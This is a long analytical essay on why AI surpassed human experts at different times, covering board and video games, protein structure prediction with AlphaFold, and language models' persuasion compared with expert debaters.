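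Each player has 16 pieces, from an elephant down to eight rabbits, and wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. A turn has up to four steps, each moving one piece by one square. Stronger pieces can push or pull weaker ones, which takes two steps. Four squares are traps, where a piece disappears unless a friendly piece stands next to it.

The number of moves is so large because each turn has four steps. There are about 30 options for each step, which would make 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences if every combination were legal. Many are not, and many others lead to the same position. Wu counted the distinct results in 14,115 games between reasonably strong players and found an average of 16,064 per turn. Other counts give about 17,000. A program that treats each step as a separate action has only about 30 options at a time, slightly fewer than in chess, but it has to choose four times per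 turn.

Syed's design worked for over a decade. Each year, the best program, running on ordinary desktop hardware, played three human defenders. The official record on the Arimaa website shows that people won every match from 2004 to 2014, never by less than 6–3. In 2011 Wu, then an undergraduate at Harvard, found that programs with a minute or two per turn couldn't search every possibility more than three turns ahead. The best human players often considered only two or three moves. Wu expected programs to catch up within one or two decades.

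It took four years. On 18 April 2015 his own program, Sharp, won the challenge 7–2.

### How Sharp narrowed the choices

Sharp used alpha-beta search, the same basic method as chess programs. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and skips a line of play once it has proved that the line can't change its decision. How much it can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. With 16,000 moves per turn, looking three turns ahead means about 4 × 10¹² sequences, but if the program always tried the best move first, it would need to examine only about 256 million.

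Wu therefore trained Sharp to predict which moves experts would play. The program describes each move by its features, such as "captures a horse" or "makes this trap safer", and learns a strength for each feature from thousands of expert games. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths. If a position had just three moves, with strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the program would predict that an expert would play them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

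The predictions were good enough to rule out most moves. Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* reports a test on 21,000 positions that Sharp had not trained on. Sharp ranked the expert's move first only 15% of the time, but ranked it in the top 1% of moves 81% of the time and in the top 20% of moves 99% of the time. In 2011, discarding 95% of the moves had already made the program stronger, because it could use the time saved to look further ahead with the rest.

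This ranking took about a tenth of a second per position, so Sharp used it only for the position on the board. For the millions of positions it searched while looking ahead, Wu wrote rules that directly generated promising moves, such as rescuing a threatened piece. These rules produced about 3% of the legal moves, with very little loss of quality as measured by Sharp's own evaluation. Sharp still searched the other moves, but less deeply, and searched again any that scored better than expected.

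Wu also let the program list single steps alongside complete four-step moves. It could then try one promising four-step move without examining every other move that began the same way.

Sharp gained about 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess in the year before it won, enough to win about ten games for every one it lost against its older version. The new rules for generating moves, which narrowed the choices, contributed only 80 of those points. Better evaluation of which pieces to place near which opposing pieces contributed almost as much, and two other changes to how Sharp evaluated positions added about 50. Wu had always regarded evaluating positions as the other main obstacle in Arimaa, because players often manoeuvre for many turns before anyone captures a piece.

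### Were the human players strong enough?

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Programs therefore caught up at Arimaa six to eleven months before they did at Go, although Arimaa has more than 60 times as many possible moves per turn. Arimaa had far fewer strong human players, which weakens this as evidence against the idea that games with fewer possible moves fall first.

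Go has had professionals for centuries, while Arimaa was 13 years old at the time of the contest. Lewis, a former British under-21 chess champion who wrote about it, called the game "hitherto almost unknown". According to Harvard's engineering school, Wu said that players were still learning and refining their strategy. If Arimaa had attracted as much human talent as Go, its best players would have been better and machines would have overtaken them later, perhaps after AlphaGo.

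The match result was also less decisive than it looks. If Sharp had been only as good as its opponents, it would have won at least seven of nine games about 9% of the time. Wu thought Sharp had probably been lucky and was not yet clearly better than the top players. He expected a team of top players to beat Sharp in a game with a week for each move. However, Sharp had won 28 of its 30 games against people in the earlier screening matches.

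A lack of interest in Arimaa would have held back the programs too. The Arimaa program Sharp was largely one person's project and ran on a desktop computer, while the strongest version of AlphaGo used more than a thousand processors and was backed by a large company. Without such resources, programs would have surpassed human experts at Go later.

So the order in which Arimaa and Go fell is weak evidence. Arimaa's own history is stronger evidence against size as a predictor. It has more than 450 times as many moves per turn as chess, yet programs written by hobbyists and students needed only 11 years of annual contests to beat human players. The winning program used an improved version of the method that had worked in chess.

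Wu also points out that a large branching factor makes a game harder for people. When machines overtake people therefore depends on whether it makes the game harder for machines than for people. In Arimaa the board changes slowly, which helps people plan and recognise patterns. In Othello one move can flip many pieces, which makes looking ahead hard for people but not for a program. This difference may explain more about when machines overtook people in the two games than the number of legal moves does.

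### How AlphaGo reduced the search

Go has about 250 moves per turn, and a game lasts around 150 turns. Its positions are also hard to judge. A chess program gets a reasonable first estimate by counting pieces, but in Go a group of stones that looks safe may be lost 30 moves later. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo used neural networks to deal with both problems.

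The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider. It first learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and was right 57% of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself and was adjusted to favor moves that led to wins.

The value network reduced how far ahead the program had to look. The researchers trained it to predict the winner from millions of positions generated by self-play. AlphaGo could then stop after some number of moves and estimate the result instead of playing every line to the end.

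During a game, AlphaGo combined the two in a search that explored moves the policy network favoured, estimated the resulting positions, and spent more time on the moves that were turning out well. Looking four moves ahead would mean 250⁴, or about 4 billion, sequences if the search considered every move, at roughly 250 per turn, but only 10,000 if it considered ten serious candidates each time. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against the European champion than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It won 5–0, a result many had thought at least a decade away.

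Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of games before each move.

Training on human games turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random play. Its search usually found better moves than its network did alone, so the network learned to imitate the search, which made later searches better. After three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

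Self-play of this kind requires exact rules, a fast simulator and a clear result. It provides an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, so the learner both wins and loses often enough to get useful feedback. But learning can begin only if random play produces useful feedback, as it did in backgammon and Go. In Arimaa, early attempts to judge positions by playing them out at random went badly wrong. One program valued an extra rabbit above the elephant, the strongest piece, because a rabbit was more likely to reach the far side of the board by chance and win. This fits the effective-horizon theory, in which learning depends on how much random play reveals about good moves.

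### Real-time games and hidden information

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it and where, so there are about 10²⁶ possible actions. A player choosing actions at random would almost never carry out a sensible plan.

DeepMind's AlphaStar chose each part of an action in turn, so it never had to compare all 10²⁶ possibilities. It began by learning to imitate humans from nearly a million recorded games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. It then improved by playing in a league of programs. Some of them trained specifically to find weaknesses in the main one, because ordinary self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating only the one before it.

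OpenAI Five learned to play the team battle game Dota 2 without studying human games. It had between 8,000 and 80,000 valid actions at each step, and a match lasted about 20,000 steps. To compensate, OpenAI trained the program on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play over ten months. It also gave the program more frequent feedback, through small rewards for things like collecting gold and staying alive. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

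Both victories over human experts came with conditions. OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without some of its items and abilities. It also received the game state as data instead of reading the screen. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

When AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–1 in early 2019, it played one of the game's three races on a single map and could see everything visible on that map at once. One of the professionals beat a version that had to move a camera as people do. The version that reached the top 0.2% later that year used a camera-like view, played all three races and had a limit on how fast it could act, but it wasn't better than the best professionals. If AI had played under the same conditions as people, it would have passed human experts in both games later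 than the dates in the table. Even so, the restricted games had far more choices per turn than chess or Go.

Hidden information helps explain why some games with fewer choices took longer. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what cards the opponent thinks you have. A player who bets big only with good cards reveals them, so a good strategy must include bluffs at the right rate. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists over 120,000 hands in January 2017. It handled the thousands of possible bets by grouping similar sizes when planning, then working out a more exact response during play.

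Stratego has a much larger hidden element. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see, and may bluff about them for hundreds of turns. A player has only about 22 legal moves at a time, fewer than in chess. DeepMind's DeepNash became one of the top three players on a large Stratego website in 2022, but no program clearly surpassed the best humans until Ataraxos in 2025. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. Stratego is the best counterexample to the idea that games with fewer legal moves per turn fall first, because it has so few and fell so late. As with Arimaa, though, part of the delay may be that few people were trying.

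In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of participants in an online league in 2022. Self-play isn't enough for this game, because a program trained only against copies of itself may learn habits that human allies don't understand or trust. Cicero therefore learned from tens of thousands of human games and the messages in them, as well as by planning. It reached expert level in the same year as DeepNash, even though Diplomacy has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders per turn, compared with 22 moves in DeepNash's game.

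### Open-ended games

Each program described so far trained on the one game it played. Researchers now also test general models on video games with long, loosely structured adventures, which the models play without any special training, so the results of the two approaches need to be treated separately.

In Minecraft, where players explore and build with almost no set goal, specially trained programs reached the first milestones. In 2022 OpenAI trained one on 70,000 hours of online video, then improved it by trial and reward until it could make diamond tools, which takes a skilled person over 20 minutes. DeepMind's Dreamer later learned to collect diamonds without human examples. Neither program had to outplay an expert at the game as a whole, so these results don't show that AI has exceeded human experts at Minecraft.

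NetHack, a dungeon game with around a hundred commands, was harder for learning programs. In a 2021 competition, the best programs with handwritten rules clearly outscored those that used neural networks, and no program finished the game. A run can last tens of thousands of turns, one mistake can end it, and the dungeon is different every time.

A Game Boy has eight buttons, so the action space in Pokémon is tiny, yet the first versions of Claude to try these games got stuck for long periods. General models have since made rapid progress. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. A month later, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the blog considers close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

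The blog argues that the model may have been the more efficient learner, since a child's brain does far more computation. It roughly estimates that one second of a child's thinking takes as much computation as 2,500 model tokens, so fifty hours would equal about 450 million tokens. However, the comparison leaves out the model's original training, which probably included many Pokémon guides, and its human baseline is a ten-year-old rather than an expert.

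ARC-AGI-3 removes that advantage by using unfamiliar games. These games have at most seven actions, and the AERA agent's failures came from not identifying what those actions did.

### Why a card game can still defeat a general model

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game for one player. In a fight, the player usually has a handful of cards and can play only a few of them each turn. Between fights, the player chooses a path and adds new cards to the deck, often from a choice of three. At most steps, the player has fewer options than in chess.

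Planned Obsolescence describes a project in which AI agents won six of ten runs at Ascension 0, the easiest difficulty level, but none of 21 at Ascension 2. That second result would be unlikely if their true chance of winning were above about 13%. The number of choices at each step is much the same at both levels, so it can't explain the drop. The agents also had software built specifically for the game, which should have helped them.

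The difficulty probably comes from how the choices combine. A card that helps in the next fight may weaken the deck an hour later, and a run involves hundreds of such decisions but gives only one result. Luck makes that result even harder to learn from, because the draw can make a good deck lose or let a poor one win.

TD-Gammon overcame a similar problem by playing 200,000 games against itself. The agents in this project played 31 recorded runs at the two levels. A general model that doesn't update its network between runs has to learn from notes or from what is in its context, and it can't build up the kind of judgement that TD-Gammon did. People also learn from few games, but they are better at it here. The blog's author judged the agents' results to be well below what a top player would achieve after 50 hours, but noted that the agents had had less time to practise.

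Memorised examples may also matter. The research group Epoch AI reported better results with the original Slay the Spire, which has been out longer. The blog's author had chosen the sequel for the forecast partly because models had less material about it to memorise. Even on the original, the AI scored far below the best human players.

The game has exact rules, a clear result and runs that a fast simulator could repeat millions of times, so nothing about it seems to rule out self-play-style training. A program trained that way might surpass experts long before a general model does. The date when AI first surpasses experts can therefore depend on whether anyone builds a specialist program, even though the action space is the same either way.

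## How was protein structure prediction solved despite its vast search space?

Protein structure prediction has a larger search space than Go, and it lacks the exact rules that let a program practice a game by playing it millions of times. Confirming a single structure in a laboratory can take years. Yet AI predictions came close to laboratory accuracy in 2020, two years before programs reached expert level at Stratego, a game with fewer moves per turn than chess.

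A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Structure prediction means working out the positions of the atoms from the order of the amino acids alone.

### Levinthal's argument

In *How to Fold Graciously*, the biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) explained why nobody could predict a protein's structure by trying every shape. He considered a protein of 150 amino acids and about 2,000 atoms. If every atom could move freely in three dimensions, describing its shape would take 6,000 independent numbers. Chemical bonds reduce these to about 450 angles, 300 of them rotations. He estimated that knowing those angles to about a tenth of a radian, or six degrees, would leave 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes. Allowing each of the 300 rotations ten settings gives the same figure.

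Trying every possible shape at a trillion per second would take about 10²⁸⁰ years. Real proteins fold in a few seconds, and Levinthal estimated that they could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

As with games, the size of the search space depends on how it is described. A chain of 100 amino acids can rotate around about 200 bonds. Even if each bond has only three settings, the chain has 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, possible shapes, which is far too many to try.

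Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. Neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable local arrangements, which then guide how the rest of the chain folds. This is like the lock whose wheels click when each is set correctly, because parts of the answer can be settled before the whole is finished.

A program could try to imitate this process by simulating the forces between atoms. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this had not worked well because the simulations need too much computation, even for moderate-sized proteins, and because it is hard to model the physics accurately enough.

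### How AlphaFold 2 avoided the search

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's structure directly from its sequence. It relies on what it learned from two large collections of data, rather than generating a huge number of shapes and testing each one.

One source of data is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the protein structures they have worked out. By 2021, researchers had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. The other source is the evolutionary record. Biologists have read the sequences of billions of proteins, mostly without knowing their structures, and one database that AlphaFold used contained 2.2 billion sequences.

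These sequences contain clues about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do less harm when the other changes to match. Positions that tend to change together across related proteins are therefore probably close together in space.

AlphaFold makes a prediction as follows:

1. It finds related sequences and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins, called templates.
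2. It estimates how each pair of amino acids is related, and repeatedly revises these estimates using the aligned sequences. It considers pairs in groups of three, because the distances must be consistent. If A is close to both B and C, then B and C can't be far apart.
3. It places all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one to build a structure.
4. It feeds the result back into the network and refines it.

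Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from this process for each protein they examined. After the first few, the structure usually improved steadily. For one difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces many times before finding a good structure. This resembles a search, but it involves 192 guided revisions rather than 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

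The network learned to make good revisions by comparing its predictions with known structures. Roughly, the error measure lines up one amino acid's predicted position and orientation with the true ones, then measures how far every atom in the protein is from its correct place. It repeats this for each amino acid and averages all the distances, capping large ones so that a few bad errors don't dominate. For 256 amino acids with about 2,000 atoms, this gives around half a million distances.

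Suppose the network predicts both halves of a protein correctly but joins them at the wrong angle. If the predicted and true structures are lined up at an amino acid in the first half, the first half matches and the second is misplaced. Lining them up at an amino acid in the second half does the reverse. About half of the distances are therefore near zero, so the network gets substantial partial credit, unlike someone who gets half the combination right on a lock that doesn't click.

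Because positions vary continuously, the training program can also calculate how a slight change to each of the network's settings would affect the error, then adjust them all at once to reduce it. A reward given only for complete success would provide much less information.

Accurate prediction also depended on having sequences from evolutionarily related proteins. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, while having more than 100 improved it little.

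### The 2020 contest

The evidence that AlphaFold worked comes mainly from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences, so a program can't look up the answers. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

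The main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula, which averages the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre. If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85.

In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, about 25 points above the next best predictions. Jumper and colleagues also report the typical error in ångströms, leaving out the worst-placed 5% of amino acids:

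| Median error in 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold's typical backbone error was less than the width of an atom.

The contest covered only 87 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold more or less independently. But AlphaFold also did well on thousands of structures that laboratories released after its training data cutoff. On 3,144 chains without a close match in the training data, its median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This test was harder because it used whole chains, where a small mistake in how two domains fit together can put many atoms in the wrong place.

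### Which experts did AlphaFold exceed?

No person can look at a protein's sequence and place thousands of atoms to within an ångström, so there is no human baseline comparable to a chess champion. The date when AI first exceeded human experts therefore depends on which alternative we compare AlphaFold with.

The closest thing protein structure prediction has to a human player is someone playing Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington in which people fold proteins on a screen. In 2011, Foldit players produced a model that helped researchers determine the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus. But Foldit's software displays the protein and scores each shape, so even these players relied heavily on a computer.

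Expert teams in CASP also used programs, along with their own judgement. Methods with human input did better than automatic servers for much of the contest's history, but *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported that the servers were approaching the accuracy of human modelling teams. The first AlphaFold beat the other teams in 2018, although its predictions were still too coarse for most biological uses. If rival teams are the baseline, AI first exceeded human experts in 2018, or in 2020 if a useful level of accuracy is also required.

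Laboratory methods differ from other baselines because predictions are scored against their results. A prediction that disagrees with the experiment loses points even if the experiment is wrong, so AlphaFold could match laboratories on accuracy but not beat them. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues think that predictions for most single proteins now agree with experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions have also helped laboratories correct minor mistakes.

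AlphaFold's clearest advantage over laboratory experiments is speed. Its network takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids, not counting the database search, while an experiment takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler et al., 2021) reports that after decades of laboratory work, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers over 260 million predictions. Some are unreliable, but AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy for each part of a structure, and these estimates are generally good.

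### What remains unsolved

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph notes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that this claim applies to a specific benchmark rather than to structural biology as a whole.

Many proteins work in groups called complexes. Predictions of complexes improved greatly in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half to high accuracy. Kagaya, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), whose group ranked first for complexes, report in *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* that they still used human judgement, refining their predictions by hand with published evidence.

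The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult to predict. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is because no evolutionary record links the two surfaces. An antibody and its target aren't inherited as a matched pair, so comparing related sequences gives few clues about where they touch.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. In that year's contest its median error for small molecules was just over 1 Å, but many predictions were poor. Teams were much less successful at predicting how strongly a molecule binds. The best rank correlation with measured strengths was only 0.42, and giving teams the true structures didn't help.

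Movement is even harder to predict. Some proteins switch between shapes as they work, and others have long stretches that never settle into one shape. The 2024 contest included ten targets with several distinct shapes. Teams had partial success with five, but accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one. In a separate test on a short flexible link between two parts of a protein, none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

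CASP (2026) therefore focused its latest round on these weaknesses. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects the best result. A ranking doesn't show how much accuracy improved, so we can't tell from it whether the 2024 plateau has ended.

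Protein design, the search for a sequence that gives a desired shape or function, has advanced quickly. There are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences of 100 amino acids. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Anthropic's general models designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets, a task that has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked.

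In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude ran specialist protein models with a budget of up to $10,000 per target. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, general models instead used reasoning and code, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. Such abilities could help with drug development but also raise concerns about biological misuse.

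### Does the case fit the rule?

Protein structure prediction is a clear exception to the idea that AI first masters tasks with small action or search spaces. AlphaFold produces a complete structure, and if that counts as one action, the action space is infinite. Someone defending the idea could instead describe the task as setting hundreds of angles one at a time, with perhaps ten options for each, although AlphaFold doesn't work that way. The action space would then be smaller than in chess, but the search space would still be enormous, so the task would remain an exception to the version of the idea based on search space.

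Protein structure prediction also counts against the prediction that AI will surpass experts at discrete problems before continuous ones. Atoms can be anywhere in space, yet AI surpassed experts here before it reached expert level at Stratego and Diplomacy, which are both discrete. Continuity may even have helped, because small changes in position cause small changes in error, which let the network learn which way to adjust.

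The rule is easier to defend without its claims about size and discreteness. AlphaFold did one narrow task with a clear score, and Shannon liked chess for similar reasons. Moult says DeepMind chose the problem because the company could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way".

That remark also suggests another explanation. If companies choose problems with clear scores, AI may master those problems sooner because they get more money and talent. The order in which AI exceeds human experts in different fields would then partly reflect where people directed their effort.

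A clear score wasn't enough on its own either. CASP had been testing predictions for 26 years before AlphaFold 2 succeeded. In that time, laboratories solved many more structures, the number of known sequences grew enormously, and neural networks improved.

RNA structure prediction is a useful comparison because the task is equally narrow and assessors use some of the same scores. RNA is a chain like a protein, but with four main building blocks instead of 20. In 2024, neural networks predicted its structure no better than older methods did, and almost all predictions were poor when no similar structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is most likely that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, because different forces hold it together and each building block has more bonds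 that can rotate.

### How stored examples made slow feedback fast

AlphaFold got immediate feedback during training because laboratories had already done the experiments, and a computer could compare each predicted structure with the stored result. Feedback on a new protein structure is very slow, which is why the fast-before-slow prediction seems to imply that AI should have struggled.

If each of the 100,000 known structures took six months to determine, together they took 50,000 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold's main training stage used about 10 million examples in roughly a week, or around 16 a second. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* that AlphaFold built on decades of experimental work.

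The prediction can therefore survive only if "fast" refers to feedback in training, which depends on what is in the archives.

A recent experiment with general AI agents shows how much stored data still matters. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave twelve agents proteins from the 2024 contest and barred them from using specialist neural networks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT score of 56.9 when it could consult databases of sequences and structures, but only 24.1 when it couldn't. Even with the databases, the agents scored less than half as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins without a template.

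The score of 24.1 may itself depend on stored examples, because general models can memorise biological data during training. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that they predict structures by recalling this data.

Zheng also tested whether physics could replace stored answers. If a program could easily tell a good structure from a bad one, an agent could make many attempts and keep the best. But Rosetta (the software behind Foldit's scores) and a traditional model of the forces between atoms did barely better than random guessing at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. This matters for Wei's rule about checking, because predictions were easy to check only for proteins whose structures were already known.

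To supplement the archive, AlphaFold's developers used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and real structures. This improved accuracy considerably. It worked because the first network was already good, so the method may help less with RNA.

A model trained on an archive also tends to share its gaps. AlphaFold learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, which mostly records proteins in fixed shapes. That probably helps explain why predicting how proteins move remains so difficult. Scoring those predictions is also a problem, because a predicted shape that matches no experiment could be wrong or could be one that nobody has observed yet.

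How soon such gaps close depends partly on the cost of new experiments. The Protein Data Bank released 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and at that rate it would take more than 800 years to collect 100,000. By contrast, the OpenBind project aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules within five years. If it succeeds, AI could reliably predict how drugs bind long before it can reliably predict RNA structure.

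## Why did language and persuasion come so early?

By the rule of thumb, language should have been one of the last skills at which AI caught up with experts. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step, and an essay or a conversation takes hundreds or thousands of steps. No rule determines which essay is best, so the only scores come from readers, who take minutes to react and often disagree. Persuasion looks even harder, because success depends on what happens in another person's mind.

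In experiments that began in October 2025, AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters did. The same year, a program first clearly surpassed the best human Stratego players, even though Stratego players have few moves to choose from each turn. Models could catch up at persuasion this quickly because most of their training didn't depend on anyone's reactions.

### Predicting the next token

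Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token across a huge archive of text. For each passage, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit if p was 1/2, 3 bits if p was 1/8, and 16.6 bits if the model spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens.

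This makes the feedback graded and dense. Training penalizes a nearly right guess less than a wild one, and it corrects the model at every token instead of at the end of the text. A 100,000-word novel provides more than 100,000 corrections, while a game of chess provides one result.

Each correction also covers the whole vocabulary. The program raises the score of the right token and lowers the scores of all the others, especially those the model had wrongly given a high probability. A learner that worked by trial and reward would find out only about the token it tried. With the ten-digit lock, next-token training would be like seeing the right digit on each wheel after every guess. A larger vocabulary requires more computation at each step, but it doesn't multiply the number of attempts. The hard part is learning patterns that carry over to new text.

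Language models train on text that people have already written, so training didn't have to wait for people to write it. Large models train on trillions of tokens. As with AlphaFold, which learned from an archive of protein structures, a computer could use stored examples to give instant feedback in place of slow feedback from the world.

The trained model then serves as a strong prior for anything else it has to learn. If its average penalty is 3 bits per token, its uncertainty at each token is about the same as in a choice among 2³ = 8 equally likely options. A 500-token answer then has around 8⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁵¹, plausible versions instead of 10²⁵⁰⁰. That is still far too many to search, but most of them are sensible text, and many may be good answers. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the model needs ten tries on average to find an answer worth rewarding, whereas a learner that typed tokens at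 random would almost never find one.

### How good can an imitator get?

Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching what people wrote, including their common mistakes. Imitation alone therefore tends to produce a model near the level of the people it imitates, as it did with AlphaStar before the program began to learn by playing.

But that level depends on whose work the model imitates. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes to compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges, who didn't know which texts were AI-written, preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt. After the models had further training on those authors' complete works, the judges preferred the AI writing in 62% of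 comparisons.

More imitation was enough to reverse the verdict, probably because the models were copying better writers than those they competed against. The result doesn't show that AI can write better than the 50 authors, or that it could develop an equally good style of its own.

Breadth and speed can also let a model surpass the people it learned from. A model trained on the work of millions of authors can draw on more facts than any one of them knows, and speed matters a great deal in persuasion.

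A model can also write several drafts and keep the best. If the quality of its drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or better than about 94% of single drafts. This gain requires a judge who can recognise the best draft. If the judge's scores correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain halves to 0.77 standard deviations.

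Training on ratings builds such a judge into the process. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. Collecting people's ratings is slow, but it only has to be done once, and the network can then score millions of new answers in moments. This pushes the model towards whatever its raters like, which may not be what experts consider good.

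### Why the verdict on literary writing is disputed

General readers and experts often prefer different literature. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a similar contest judged by 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked only from prompts, the trained readers favoured the human excerpts for quality by a factor of about eight, while general readers favoured the AI excerpts by odds of nearly two to one.

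The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the trained readers scored 0.41 on writing quality and the general readers 0.08. One general reader's opinion is therefore almost useless for predicting another's. A developer could still learn the general readers' average taste, but would need many ratings because each one is very noisy.

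The five earlier studies compared in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) show the same split. AI beat average writers in one study and top writers, including Shakespeare, in another, both judged by average readers. Professional writers beat AI in the two studies judged by literary experts. In the fifth, writing students judged work by AI and by other writing students, and the two roughly tied.

Literary writing therefore has no single date at which AI exceeded experts. AI has probably done so when general readers judge short pieces, but with expert readers the result depends on whether the model has trained on the right books. These contests used excerpts in the style of known authors, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can write a good novel, which readers judge after hours of reading, based on how hundreds of pages fit together.

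Persuasion avoids part of this problem, because when the aim is to change ordinary people's opinions, their reactions are the right measure, even if they have poor taste in arguments.

### AI against expert persuaders

The first AI systems to face professional debaters could not match them. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), even an older model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth among the 21 competitors. Raters scored it higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence, originality and most other matters of substance.

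*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with experts. The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuasion targets. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation about it and then rated it again. The policies included keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants and legalising assisted suicide. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

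The AI persuaders were general models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, with instructions to rely on information. Their human opponents ranged from random online workers to champions:

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
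| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

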